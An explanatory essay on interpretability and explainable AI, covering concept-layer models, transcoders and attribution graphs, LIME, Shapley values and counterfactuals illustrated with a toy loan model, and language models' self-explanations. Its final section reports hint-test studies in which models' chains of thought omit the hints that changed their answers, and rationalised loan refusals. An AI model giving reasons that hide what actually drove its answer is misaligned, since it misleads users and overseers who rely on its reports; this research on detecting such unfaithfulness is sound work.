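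Steerling-8B also learned to fill in hidden words, which makes it easier to measure the effect of a word in the prompt. The usual method is to remove the word and see how the output changes. An ordinary language model may respond unpredictably to the gap, but Steerling-8B's training often included such gaps.

The model came within about 10 per cent of the average test results of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. In experiments with smaller models, the concept layer reduced performance slightly, but the reduction did not grow with scale, and the models' concepts matched human labels better as the models got larger. This is good evidence against the idea that interpretability must make a language model much worse, though it is still a prediction that the reduction will stay small for the largest models.

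Steerling-8B provides a more limited understanding. Its last step is like Caruana's additive model, with concepts in place of age and asthma. But Caruana's inputs came from a patient's file, while an opaque network computes the strengths of Steerling-8B's concepts. A user can learn that the concept "medical advice" contributed to an answer without learning how the network decided that the conversation was about medicine. Finding that out requires looking inside the network, as it does for the many language models that were not designed to be readable.

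### Why single neurons mislead

A *neuron* in a network computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a non-linear function to the result. Many neurons are active for several unrelated things, partly because a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a pattern of activity across several of them. This makes it harder to tell what a single neuron represents.

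A tiny invented network with two neurons can represent three concepts this way:

| Concept present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | 1 | 0 |
| capital city | 0 | 1 |
| horse | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Someone looking only at neuron 1 would find it active for both Texas and horses, and might look for a connection between them. Detecting horses requires adding the values of the two neurons and checking whether the total exceeds, say, 1.2. That works as long as only one concept is present. If a text is about the capital of Texas, both neurons have a value of 1 and the test wrongly detects horses. Networks can tolerate such errors because most concepts are absent from most texts.

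To find such patterns, researchers train a second network called a *transcoder*. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, describe how it works. It receives the same input as one of the original network's layers and learns to reproduce that layer's output, but it has many more units than the layer. Training minimises

reconstruction error + λ × total activity of the units,

where λ sets the price of activity. The price keeps most units at zero for any given input, so each active one tends to have a narrower meaning. These units are the *features*. Researchers usually name a feature by looking at texts in which it is active. If these all mention Texas, they call it a Texas feature.

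However, the features may not be the network's own parts. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) found that giving transcoders more units produced more features, but these were mostly finer divisions of the old ones rather than anything new. The number of features therefore depends partly on how many units the researcher chooses. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still works with neurons directly, citing earlier results that neurons can describe a computation about as compactly as learned features can.

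### From features to an attribution graph

*Circuit tracing* uses features to find out which parts of a network led to a particular output. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published its version in 2025. It has roughly these steps:

1. Researchers build a *replacement model*, in which transcoders take the place of the original layers they imitate. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *WASD*, describe it as an approximation that exposes how the parts depend on one another.
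2. They run it on one prompt and add a correction wherever the transcoder's output differs from the original layer's. With these corrections, the replacement gives the same output as the original for this prompt.
3. They hold fixed some of the remaining non-linear steps, including *attention*, by which the network decides which earlier words to draw on at each position. What remains between one feature and the next is then just multiplication and addition.
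4. They calculate how much each feature contributes to each later one, by multiplying its activity by the strength of the connection. If a Texas feature has an activity of 3 and a connection of 0.5 to a later feature, it contributes 1.5.
5. They draw the result as an *attribution graph*, with prompt words, features, corrections and possible outputs as points and the contributions as arrows. Then they delete the points and arrows that matter least.

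The graph can still be large. When Mazur and colleagues adapted the method to image generators, a typical graph for a single feature in the picture began with about 10,000 points. Merging copies of the same feature at different places in the image left about 1,000, and pruning removed more than half of those.

In Anthropic's best-known example, the model completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. It could in principle have memorised the connection between Dallas and the answer, Austin. In the graph, the word "Dallas" leads to features for Texas, while "capital" leads to features that favour naming a capital. Together these activate features that favour "Austin". The graph also has a weaker direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use both a two-step method and something like a shortcut.

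The researchers then tested the graph by replacing the activity of the Texas features with that of California features from another prompt, and the model answered "Sacramento". This result is much stronger evidence than the graph alone, because it confirms a prediction about how the model would respond to a change. Arora and colleagues report that researchers have found very similar steps in Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model.

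Anthropic's researchers said in 2025 that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from those successes. Because the method holds attention fixed, a graph can't show why the network drew on one word rather than another. Where the transcoders reproduce a layer badly, the graph contains large corrections that nobody can interpret.

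Yu and colleagues tested whether the most important parts of a graph are enough to produce the output. In the small language model Gemma-2-2B, they fixed the activity of the 3, 5 or 10 features that contributed most and made small changes to the prompt. If these features determined the output, it should have stayed the same. It did so only 31 to 46 per cent of the time in a task on the sentiment of film reviews, and 48 to 50 per cent in one on completing factual statements.

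For the film reviews, their own method kept the output the same about 92 per cent of the time, using fewer than two features on average. But the method searches for features that pass this test and sets them to 6.5 times their highest observed activity. This shows how to force an output, not how the network normally produces it. The test is also strict for the graphs, because a computation can depend on dozens of features without any ten of them being enough on their own. Still, the result is a good reason not to explain an output from only the few largest arrows.

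When a graph works, it helps a person understand how the model handles one prompt. The Dallas graph, for example, helps a person predict what happens if the state changes. Finding out whether the model handles other questions the same way requires more graphs.

### Describing the graphs automatically

Interpreting each graph takes experts a lot of time, so Arora and colleagues built a program to do it. The program calculates which words in the prompt activated each neuron in a graph and which possible outputs that neuron made more likely. It then groups neurons that are similar in both respects, and a language model describes each group.

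A second language model checks each description by using it to predict where the group will be active or which outputs the group will make more likely. The score is the correlation between the predictions and the actual values, so a perfect description would get 1. On questions like the one about Dallas, human descriptions of what activated the groups averaged 0.779 and automatic ones 0.774. Automatic descriptions of the groups' effects on the output scored higher than human ones, at 0.812 against 0.648.

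Some failures don't show in the averages. The "say Austin" group matters most for the answer, but the automatic description of what activated it scored only 0.437, compared with 0.665 for the human description. Researchers also already knew what to expect for these questions.

The program was more useful on a less familiar problem, in which a particular prompt made Llama 3.1 8B give harmful medical advice. It found groups of neurons responsible for the advice, and the researchers could change the model's behaviour by changing those neurons' activity.

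Checking a description by its predictions is close to the test of understanding that de Regt proposed for scientists, except that here a language model makes the predictions. A good score shows that the description contains useful information, but a person still has to read the descriptions and work out how the groups combine. The method will probably help most by making it practical to study many more outputs, including some whose graphs turn out to be confusing.

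### Taking the parameters apart

Attribution graphs describe a network's activations. Bushnaq and colleagues analysed the parameters instead. They trained a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, then broke its tables of parameters into simple pieces.

Each piece has a pattern v that it responds to and a pattern u that it adds to the output. A table W is approximately the sum of its pieces:

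W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

For example, suppose a piece has v = (1, −1) and u = (3, 0). If the incoming activations are (5, 2), the piece measures 5 − 2 = 3 and adds 3 × (3, 0) = (9, 0). If they are (4, 4), it measures 4 − 4 = 0 and adds nothing.

There are infinitely many ways to break up a table like this, so the researchers looked for one in which the model needs as few pieces as possible for each input. They also required that removing any combination of the other pieces, partly or completely, would not change the output much. During training, a program searched for the most damaging combination. Without this requirement, the method could make a separate piece for each training example, which would reproduce every output without showing how the model works.

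They ended up with about 10,000 pieces in use, and the model needed an average of 205 of them for each token. Many had a recognisable role. One was active on the word "it" and worked with another to help detect phrases such as "it is". The number of pieces in use did not grow when the researchers allowed for more, unlike the number of features from a transcoder.

The division into pieces is still imperfect. With all the pieces, the model predicted text as well as the original had after 82 per cent of its training. That fell to about 12 per cent with only the pieces that the method classed as necessary for each token. A longer search could also find pieces classed as unnecessary whose removal changed the output drastically. The pieces that people can list for an output therefore leave out much of what produced it.

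Bushnaq and colleagues also drew attribution graphs with these pieces, but they caution that these graphs do not explain the computation. An arrow shows how strongly one part influenced another but not what function connects them, so nobody could work out the model's output from the graph alone.

In the second loan model, an applicant with a good income, low debt and no late payments scores 40. One common way to calculate the arrows uses the slope of the score at that point, and it gives 30 points each to income and low debt. Each number is right by itself, since her score would fall by 30 if she lost either advantage. But if she lost both, it would fall by 40, not 60. The arrows don't show that the formula multiplies the two inputs, and without knowing this a person can't predict what happens when both change. In a neural network, thousands of parts may combine in ways like this.

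Finally, the researchers altered the model by hand. They found a piece that was active after the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", and changed its output pattern so that the model would put an "o" next. The edit worked but had some side effects on other text. Ordinary retraining on 947 examples gave the same result with fewer side effects. Retraining on only 10 examples did less damage to the surrounding text than the manual edit, but more to text elsewhere.

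They admit that they chose this example because it looked easy, but they correctly predicted the effect of changing particular parameters. The 1990s researchers could not have done this for the asthma pattern in their neural networks. The piece they edited controls one small behavior, in a model with less than a hundredth of Steerling-8B's parameters. They have only begun to study how the pieces combine at the network's non-linear steps, which they would need to know to reconstruct the whole computation.

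## Explaining a single decision to a person

A refused loan applicant needs an answer long before anyone has worked out how a neural network's parts combine. Engineers usually get her one without opening the model. Like the adviser who ticked "low debt" and ran the bank's software again, they change the input and watch the output. Rudin would prefer the bank to use a readable model, but many banks already have models that nobody can read. The best-known methods for explaining their decisions are LIME, Shapley values and counterfactual explanations. The second loan model is small enough to try all three by hand:

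score = 10 × income + 10 × low debt + 20 × income × low debt − 15 × late payment

The applicant has a good income, high debts and a late payment. She scores −5, and the pass mark is 20.

### LIME

A model can be too complicated to describe as a whole and still behave simply around one case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, built a method called LIME on this idea. A program makes many altered copies of the case, such as an email with some words removed or a photograph with some patches greyed out, and runs each through the model. It then fits a simple model to the results, usually a weighted sum, and the copies most like the original count most. The explanation is the simple model g that minimises

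Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g),

where f(z) is the black box's output for an altered copy z, π(z) is a weight that shrinks as z becomes less like the original, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues used the penalty to rule out any explanation with more than a fixed number of words or patches.

With only eight possible loan applications, the program can use all of them. Suppose it divides a copy's weight by three for each difference from the applicant's file. The best-fitting sum then starts at 21.25, adds 15 for her good income, and subtracts 25 for her high debts and 15 for the late payment. The result is −3.75, close to her real score of −5.

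Dividing by three was an arbitrary choice. If all eight applications counted equally, her income would get +20 and her debts −20. If only the most similar ones counted, the figures would approach +10 and −30. They vary because a plain sum can't represent the 20-point bonus for having both advantages, so LIME has to divide it between income and debts. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that users shouldn't overlook this kind of uncertainty. Chou, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, list the size of the neighbourhood, the random choice of copies and differences between the cases as sources of this uncertainty.

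LIME can still expose a serious fault, such as the Clever Hans problem, by listing a few words. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues used it on a program that classified internet posts as being about Christianity or atheism, with 94 per cent accuracy on posts it hadn't seen. For one post, the most important words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism group.

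The units of the explanation also limit what it can express. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". No selection of patches would explain that label, since the colour covers the whole picture.

### Shapley values

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley devised a fair way to divide a game's winnings among cooperating players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, used his formula in SHAP, their method for explaining a model's output. SHAP treats the features as the players and divides among them the difference between the output for the case being explained and the output for a comparison case, the *baseline*.

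The calculation starts from the baseline and switches the features to the applicant's values one at a time, noting how much the score changes at each step. The change can depend on which features have already switched, so each feature gets its average over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features other than i, and n is the total number of features. The term v(S) is the model's score when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the baseline's. The first bracket is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

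An approved applicant with a good income, low debt and no late payment scores 40. The baseline is all zeros, meaning a poor income, high debt and no late payment, and it scores 0. The order in which her inputs switch from the baseline affects how much each one adds. If her income switches first, it adds 10, and her low debt then adds 30 because it also triggers the bonus. In the opposite order, her debt adds 10 and her income adds 30. Income and debt each average 20, which adds up to her score of 40. The slopes in the attribution graph were 30 each, which added up to 60.

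Lundberg and Lee showed that only Shapley values satisfy three conditions together. The contributions must add up to the output, a missing feature must contribute nothing, and a feature's contribution must not shrink if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much as before to every combination of other features. The conditions are sensible, but they don't determine the baseline.

The refused applicant's explanation depends on the baseline. If the baseline is all zeros, her income gets +10, her late payment gets −15, and her debts get 0 because the baseline applicant also has high debts. If the baseline is the approved applicant, the refused applicant's income gets 0, her debts −30 and her late payment −15. SHAP programs often compare a case with the average of many people in the training data. If all eight kinds of applicant were equally common, her income would get +7.5,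 her debts −12.5 and her late payment −7.5.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation leaves out contributions altogether. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of someone who didn't get a loan with an income of £30,000 but would have got it with £45,000. To find such a statement for a complex model, they search for the altered case x′ that minimises

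λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

where y′ is the output the person wanted and d measures how far x′ is from the real case x. They increase λ until the output is close enough to y′. For d, they suggest adding up the change in each feature, divided by how far people in the data typically are from the median of that feature. This tends to leave most features unchanged, so the explanation stays short.

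For the second loan model, the search takes three runs. The applicant would score −15 with a poor income, 10 with no late payment, and 25 with low debt. Low debt is the only single change that would get her the loan.

Which change is smallest is less clear for the first loan model, in which the applicant needed 2,500 less debt, 5,000 more income or two more years at her address. Suppose people are typically 5,000 from the median debt, 8,000 from the median income and six years from the median time at an address. Dividing each change by the typical distance gives 0.5 for debt, 0.625 for income and 0.33 for time at her address, so the bank would tell her she needed two more years there. In a town where people are typically only two years from the median time at an address, that change would measure 1 and the bank would tell her to reduce her debt instead, so her explanation would depend on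 who else lives in the town.

Wachter and colleagues ran into worse problems with a small neural network that predicted law students' grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. Race was recorded as 0 or 1, but their first search for counterfactuals produced values such as 0.3 and −0.4. When they allowed only 0 and 1, the search produced grade averages of 8.4 and −1.6. Scaling the distance by each feature's spread removed the absurd grades. The searches also showed that the network would predict better scores for black students if their race were recorded as white. Such a counterfactual is evidence that race affected the prediction. Wachter and colleagues point out that race may still have mattered even when a counterfactual leaves it unchanged.

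The same kind of search on an image can find a change that is too small to see but makes the model give a completely different answer. This change fits the formula for a counterfactual, but a person learns almost nothing from it. Wachter and colleagues conclude that the altered case has to be possible as well as close to the original.

Chou and colleagues, who reviewed the main algorithms, object more generally that the explanations report spurious correlations instead of causes. This seems wrong about the model, because low debt does change its output, but it is right about the applicant's life. The first loan model would have approved her with an income of 35,000 if nothing else had changed. But if she moved to another city for a job with that salary, her time at her address would drop to zero, she would score 3.5 − 2.8 = 0.7, and the model would refuse her again. Wachter and colleagues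 suggest calculating such changes together, which requires knowing which changes occur together in real life.

### Different answers to different questions

| Method | Good income | High debts | Late payment | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley, all zeros | +10 | 0 | −15 | Why −5 rather than the 0 of someone with a poor income, high debts and no late payment? |
| Shapley, approved applicant | 0 | −30 | −15 | Why −5 rather than 40? |
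| Shapley, average applicant | +7.5 | −12.5 | −7.5 | Why −5 rather than the average of 7.5? |
| LIME | +15 | −25 | −15 | How does the score vary among similar applications? |
| Counterfactual | no effect | decisive | no effect | Which single change would have led to approval? |

The score for her debts ranges from 0 to −30 depending on the baseline, and none of these scores is a mistake. The baseline serves as Lipton's foil. A bank that leaves it at the software's default of zero has chosen a foil without noticing. That foil is a strange one here, because the model would refuse the baseline applicant too.

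The applicant wants to know why the bank refused her rather than approved her, so the approved applicant is a better baseline. Even then, the late payment gets −15, although it made no difference to the decision, because these figures explain her score. If we apply the same method to the decision itself, counting approval as 1 and refusal as 0, her debts get −1 and the late payment gets 0. With all zeros as the baseline, every feature gets 0, because that baseline is also refused.

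### Does the explanation depend on the model?

Real models are too large for anyone to check an explanation by hand like this, so researchers began with a very basic test of whether the explanation changes when the model does.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested methods that highlight the pixels behind an image model's answer. They replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, one layer after another, starting from the output. This erases what the network learned, so an explanation of its answers ought to change. In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised over 95 per cent of the wrong labels. They then compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

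Some popular methods, including guided backpropagation, failed the randomisation test. Guided backpropagation works backwards from the answer to the pixels, discarding negative values. Its heatmaps hardly changed, however many of the model's layers the researchers randomised. They had looked convincing because they traced the outlines of objects, but an edge detector, a simple program that uses no trained model, drew very similar pictures. The heatmaps did change for Grad-CAM and for the plain gradient, which measures how much a small change in each pixel would change the output.

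Comparing the pictures by eye would have been a poor test. With a method called integrated gradients, the shape of a bird was still visible after several layers had been randomized, even though the correlation between the old and new values, with their signs included, had fallen to zero almost immediately.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of these checks depend on the task. When each image contained two objects and only one determined the label, plain and guided backpropagation both highlighted that object, and both gave clearly different heatmaps for a random network. Failing on one set of images therefore doesn't mean a method will fail on others. A method that passes may still describe the model wrongly, because passing only shows that its explanations depend on the model.

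### When methods disagree

Practitioners often find that explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 said they had often seen this. One had seen two explanations of a refused loan that disagreed about whether a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal or against it.

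Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on four datasets. They measured, for example, what fraction of the most important features two explanations shared, and whether the features were in the same order. For a neural network that predicted whether defendants would reoffend, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for several defendants. The methods disagreed more on a dataset of 1,000 German loan applicants with 20 features each. On news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the top words in the same position. LIME and SHAP agreed well on photographs when both used large patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

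In an online study, researchers showed pairs of conflicting explanations to people who work with explanation methods and asked them which they would rely on. In 86 per cent of the responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

Krishna and colleagues' measures don't separate errors from differences in the question each explanation answers. Compared with all zeros, the two most important features for the refused applicant are her late payment, then her income. Compared with the approved applicant, they are her debts, then her late payment. By these measures, the two explanations share half their top features and rank none in the same position, yet both are correct. Disagreement is harder to justify when two methods use the same baseline and explain the same quantity.

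Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, survey 105 works and conclude that every method for scoring features makes assumptions. An important one is how to fill in a "missing" feature. A program can use values from random people, or only from people who resemble the applicant in the features that aren't missing. The results agree only if the features are unrelated. Suppose women in the data tend to earn less and a model uses income but not sex. If the program fills in incomes from people of the same sex, sex can get a share of the score. An auditor looking for indirect discrimination might want that, but it would be false to tell the applicant that the model used her sex.

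Some disagreement between explanations comes from the models. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared models that made the same predictions, using 24 datasets. Feature scores agreed strongly between models of the same type but much less between different types, such as a linear model and one built from decision trees. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features carry overlapping information, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete. If a bank's records contain both income and tax paid, one good model may rely on income and another on tax. If retraining replaces one model with the other, the ranking must change or it will be wrong about one of them. The bank can avoid this by not ranking income and tax against each other, which is probably what it should do if it wants to explain its lending and not just one version of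 its software.

### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a more troubling result about SHAP and integrated gradients. It covers any method with two properties:

- It is *complete*: the contributions add up to the difference between the output and the average output for the baseline.
- It is *linear*: if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's contribution depends only on its own function.

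Suppose someone uses the contribution of income to decide whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower the score. The theorem concerns how often they can be right in the worst case about models of each kind. For any such method and any rule for reading its results,

success rate on models where it rises + success rate on models where it falls ≤ 1.

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so relying on the contribution is not guaranteed to be better than guessing. The same is true when deciding whether a feature matters at all near the applicant's case. The proof requires that the model could be any of a wide enough range of functions, as ordinary neural networks can, and that the baseline includes cases some distance from the applicant's.

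Two invented models that use only income show why. One gives a third of a point for every 1,000 of income. The other gives a point for every 1,000 up to 20,000 and subtracts one for every 1,000 above that. Both give 10 points to a person who earns 30,000 and none to a person who earns nothing. If the baseline is zero income, a complete method must therefore give income a contribution of +10 in both. But a pay rise would raise this person's score under the first model and lower it under the second. The contribution depends on the model's output at zero income, far from the applicant's, and Bilodeau and colleagues show that someone can adjust a model there to produce any contribution without changing it near the applicant.

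Worst cases might never occur in practice, so they also trained ten neural networks on each of eight ordinary datasets, one of them about credit approval. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range and recorded what happened to the output. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost all the tests. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on tables of data, though not on images. This makes sense, because both look at how the model behaves near the given input.

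Even given the theorem, Shapley values correctly divide up the difference from a baseline, and for a linear model they show which way each feature pushes. But people routinely take a contribution of zero to mean that a feature doesn't matter, which is wrong even for the small loan model. Her debts got a contribution of 0 against the baseline of all zeros, although they were the only thing keeping her from getting the loan.

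### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model to find out. The applicant who asks whether low debt would have got her the loan needs only one extra run, and nobody has to work out how much each feature contributed. Testing many possible changes takes many more runs. They estimate that about 20,000 runs would catch over 90 per cent of models that respond to a ten-pixel watermark, with no false alarms, provided the output can't change too abruptly. Feature scores may be most useful for suggesting which changes to test, as the heatmaps did for the horse photographs.

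Researchers also test feature scores by changing the input, with mixed results. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) measured the faithfulness of SHAP and LIME with a rank correlation, on which random scores get about 0 and perfect ones would get 1. For models that predicted Californian house prices, SHAP got 0.63 and LIME 0.71. For models that judged wine quality from 11 correlated chemical measurements, SHAP got only 0.29 and LIME 0.31. The wine results are better than chance, but too low for a user to rely on how the methods rank the measurements.

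The results are weaker inside language models. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares the SHAP scores of 116 internal features of a language model with each feature's real effect, measured by turning its activity up or down. The scores had a correlation of 0.26 to 0.28 with the size of the effect, but no detectable relation to whether the feature pushed the output up or down. The weights of a simple linear classifier predicted that direction better, with a correlation of 0.41.

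Even a test by intervention has to specify what it is testing. Researchers who work on text often test for two properties. *Sufficiency* means that the model gives nearly the same answer when it gets only the words in the explanation, and *comprehensiveness* means that the answer changes a lot when those words are deleted. Suppose a model refuses a loan to an applicant with a poor income and high debts. Her income is a sufficient explanation, since the model would refuse her even if her debts were low, but not a comprehensive one, since her debts would still lead to a refusal if her income were good. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that each of these two tests and a third common one can rank a pair of explanations in the opposite order from the other two. They argue that requiring an explanation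 to be "faithful" is incomplete until someone specifies what the explanation claims, which cases to compare and how to combine the results. The purpose of the explanation can settle some of these choices, though perhaps not all.

That seems right, and it also makes the disagreements less puzzling, but it doesn't excuse every method. Guided backpropagation produced the same output whatever the network had learned, so it doesn't explain the network well, whichever question we ask.

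An explanation should also come with its limits. Ribeiro and colleagues note that LIME can report how well its simple model fits the altered copies, and a poor fit is a reason not to use that model. *GRANITE* (2026) describes a way to look for regions of the data where different methods agree. In the loan model, the methods disagree because of the bonus. Low debt is always worth 30 points for people with a good income and 10 for people with a poor income, so the methods agree within each group. Here it is better to give two short explanations, each with the region it applies to, than one that averages them.

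Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, want researchers to test methods on dozens of datasets, state where they work, and confirm their results in new experiments. They also describe a useful precaution against plausible nonsense from a study of heart disease, in which specialists reviewed a method's chosen gene combinations mixed with random ones, without knowing which were which. A bank could likewise mix random reasons into the explanations its loan officers review. If the officers find the random reasons as convincing as the real ones, their approval is not evidence that the explanations are right.

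### Choosing what to tell the applicant

A true explanation can still be useless to the person who receives it, because facts that serve one purpose may be irrelevant to another. Wachter and colleagues distinguish three things people may want: to understand the decision, to contest it, or to get a different one next time.

A loan applicant who wants to be approved next time needs to know which causes she can change. Her age might matter more than her debts in some other model, but she couldn't act on that information. An applicant who wants to contest the decision may care most about what she can't change, such as her sex, or about a wrong entry in her file. An engineer who suspects a fault needs to see the features that affected the decision but shouldn't have, even if their effect was small. The word "Posting" exposed the problem in the program for sorting posts, which a summary restricted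 to sensible-looking words would have hidden.

How much to say also depends on the listener. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that nobody can understand even a plain weighted sum if it has hundreds of terms. The data scientists Krishna and colleagues interviewed typically looked at the top 5 to 10 features, and the applicant will probably want fewer. The method can also give the user more to take in. According to *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), versions of Shapley values that average over correlated features tend to spread the credit more evenly.

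Giving a fixed number of reasons is risky. American lenders must send a refused applicant a list of "principal reasons". Shanklin and colleagues examine a US bank's proposal for choosing these reasons, which ranks possible lists of a set length by their average Shapley contribution. If our applicant's list has two reasons and the baseline is the approved applicant, it will contain her debts and her late payment. The late payment did lower her score, but she may well spend a year keeping up her payments when low debt alone would have been enough. If the list has one reason and the baseline is all zeros, it will contain only the late payment, and she will make the same mistake as the applicant with the persuasive adviser.

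People can also understand the same words differently. Sanchez and Yu note that "bias" means a systematic error to a statistician and unfairness to a regulator. An applicant who reads "Your income contributed +10" could easily think the bank found her income good enough, when it was only better than the baseline income.

### When a simplification becomes false

"The bank refused you because of your debts" is incomplete but true. A simplification becomes false when it leads the listener to a wrong conclusion about something she is likely to ask or do. By this standard, whether a simplification is acceptable depends on who hears it.

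Rounding is the simplest case. In the first loan model, the applicant needed to reduce her debts from 14,000 to 11,500. If a clerk tells her "about 12,000", she will pay off 2,000, score 0.9 and miss the pass mark of 1. If he rounds by the same amount in the other direction and says "11,000", she will pay off 500 more than she had to and get the loan.

Leaving out a condition can do more harm. "Low debt gets you the loan" is true for the applicant with a good income. If she repeats it to a friend with a poor income, he will pay off his debts, score 10 and fail. A leaflet for all customers therefore has to mention both requirements, even though a letter to this applicant doesn't. Her letter should mention that the bank may change its model before she applies again, since a higher pass mark could make her late payment matter.

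A bank can also mislead people using only true statements. Mattioli and colleagues mention the risk of *fairwashing*, in which gaps in an explanation make an unfair model look fair. If the bank tells a woman that lower debts would have changed the decision, but not that being a man would have changed it too, the explanation will pass any test that checks only whether the stated counterfactual is true. Somebody has to run the model with her sex changed to catch the omission, and she won't know to ask for that unless she already suspects that her sex mattered.

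Careful wording also doesn't guarantee that the applicant will understand. Zhong separates giving an account from the listener's interpretation of it, and treats her understanding as something to find out. The easiest way to do so is to let her ask another question. Chou and colleagues report that Miller's review describes explanation as a conversation. A conversation can start with much less information than a letter that has to anticipate everything. The bank can begin with her debts. If she asks about the late payment, the bank can tell her that it lowered her score by 15 points, and that she would still have got the loan if her debt had been low.

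## Explanations that language models write about themselves

A language model can hold that kind of conversation without a clerk, even about its own decisions. Suppose a bank uses one to read loan files and write "approve" or "refuse". If an applicant asks why it refused her, it replies that her debts are too high for her income, and it will answer as many follow-up questions as she likes. Unlike MYCIN, the model has no stored rule to print, so it generates its explanation as it generates all its text, by continuing the text so far.

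### Explanation or rationalisation

Suppose the applicant's file also contains a note from the branch manager, "I'd turn this one down", and the model approves the same file when the note is removed. The model's explanation that it refused her because of her debts may then be a *rationalisation*, a reason that makes a decision look sensible but played no part in it. High debts might justify the refusal, but if she pays them off and the note stays in her file, the model may refuse her again.

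The reply explains the decision only if the reason it gives made a difference to that decision. The bank can check this by changing the debts in the applicant's file and running the model again. If the model refuses only files with both high debts and a discouraging note, "your debts" is true and she can act on it, but it is the wrong answer if she asks why her neighbour got a loan with the same debts, because his file had no note.

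When the model writes its reply, it can read the file and the verdict and guess, as any outsider could. It can also use results it computed while reading the file, which attention makes available to later steps. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines the *privileged access hypothesis* as the idea that a model, suitably prompted, can use such internal information to interpret itself better than an outside observer of its behaviour could.

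The reasons people give for their own choices raise a similar doubt. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often have no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. When they explain a choice, they may rely on the context and on general beliefs about how people decide. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) connects this work to language models and describes a later experiment. Participants chose the more attractive of two faces, and the researchers sometimes secretly swapped the photographs before asking for a reason. Many participants didn't notice and gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected. Their wording differed little from that of people who were shown the face they had chosen.

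The case against human self-knowledge is weaker than it may sound. Smith and Miller objected in 1978 that Nisbett and Wilson had compared individuals' reports with effects measured across groups, which can't show what any one person had access to. Ericsson and Simon distinguished between people reporting what they are attending to during a task, which can be reliable, and explaining afterwards why they did something, which requires inference.

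Language models produce both kinds of text. The applicant's reply came after the decision, but many models also write a *chain of thought*, the intermediate reasoning before an answer, which looks more like thinking aloud. Šekrst and Geld cite a review of 94 studies in which thinking aloud had no detectable average effect on people's accuracy. But language models get more questions right when they write out their steps. Every word they write becomes input for the next, so the written reasoning can help cause the answer.

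It isn't always. When Anthropic researchers cut chains of thought short or put mistakes in them in 2023, the answer often stayed the same.

### The hint test

Researchers usually can't check a chain of thought against the true causes of an answer, because they don't know them. The hint test gets around this by planting a cause. A model answers a multiple-choice question, then answers it again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a professor's supposed opinion. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions it:

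faithfulness rate = switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ all switched answers

The manager's note in the loan file would work the same way.

The method comes from Miles Turpin and colleagues' *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). As Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*, they added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer supposedly suggested by an expert, and found that these changed models' answers without appearing in the reasoning. In 2025 Anthropic applied the test to models trained to reason at length, using six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hints that had changed its answers only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39 per cent. The unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so brevity alone doesn't explain the omissions. When further training made a model exploit hints more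 often, its reasoning mentioned this less than 2 per cent of the time.

Young repeated the test in 2026 on 12 models whose parameters are public, with 498 questions and 41,832 runs. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times and acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of those cases. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent and had no clear relation to their size. The kind of hint mattered a lot:

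| Hint | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in an earlier conversation" | 35.5% |
| An expert believes this answer | 53.9% |
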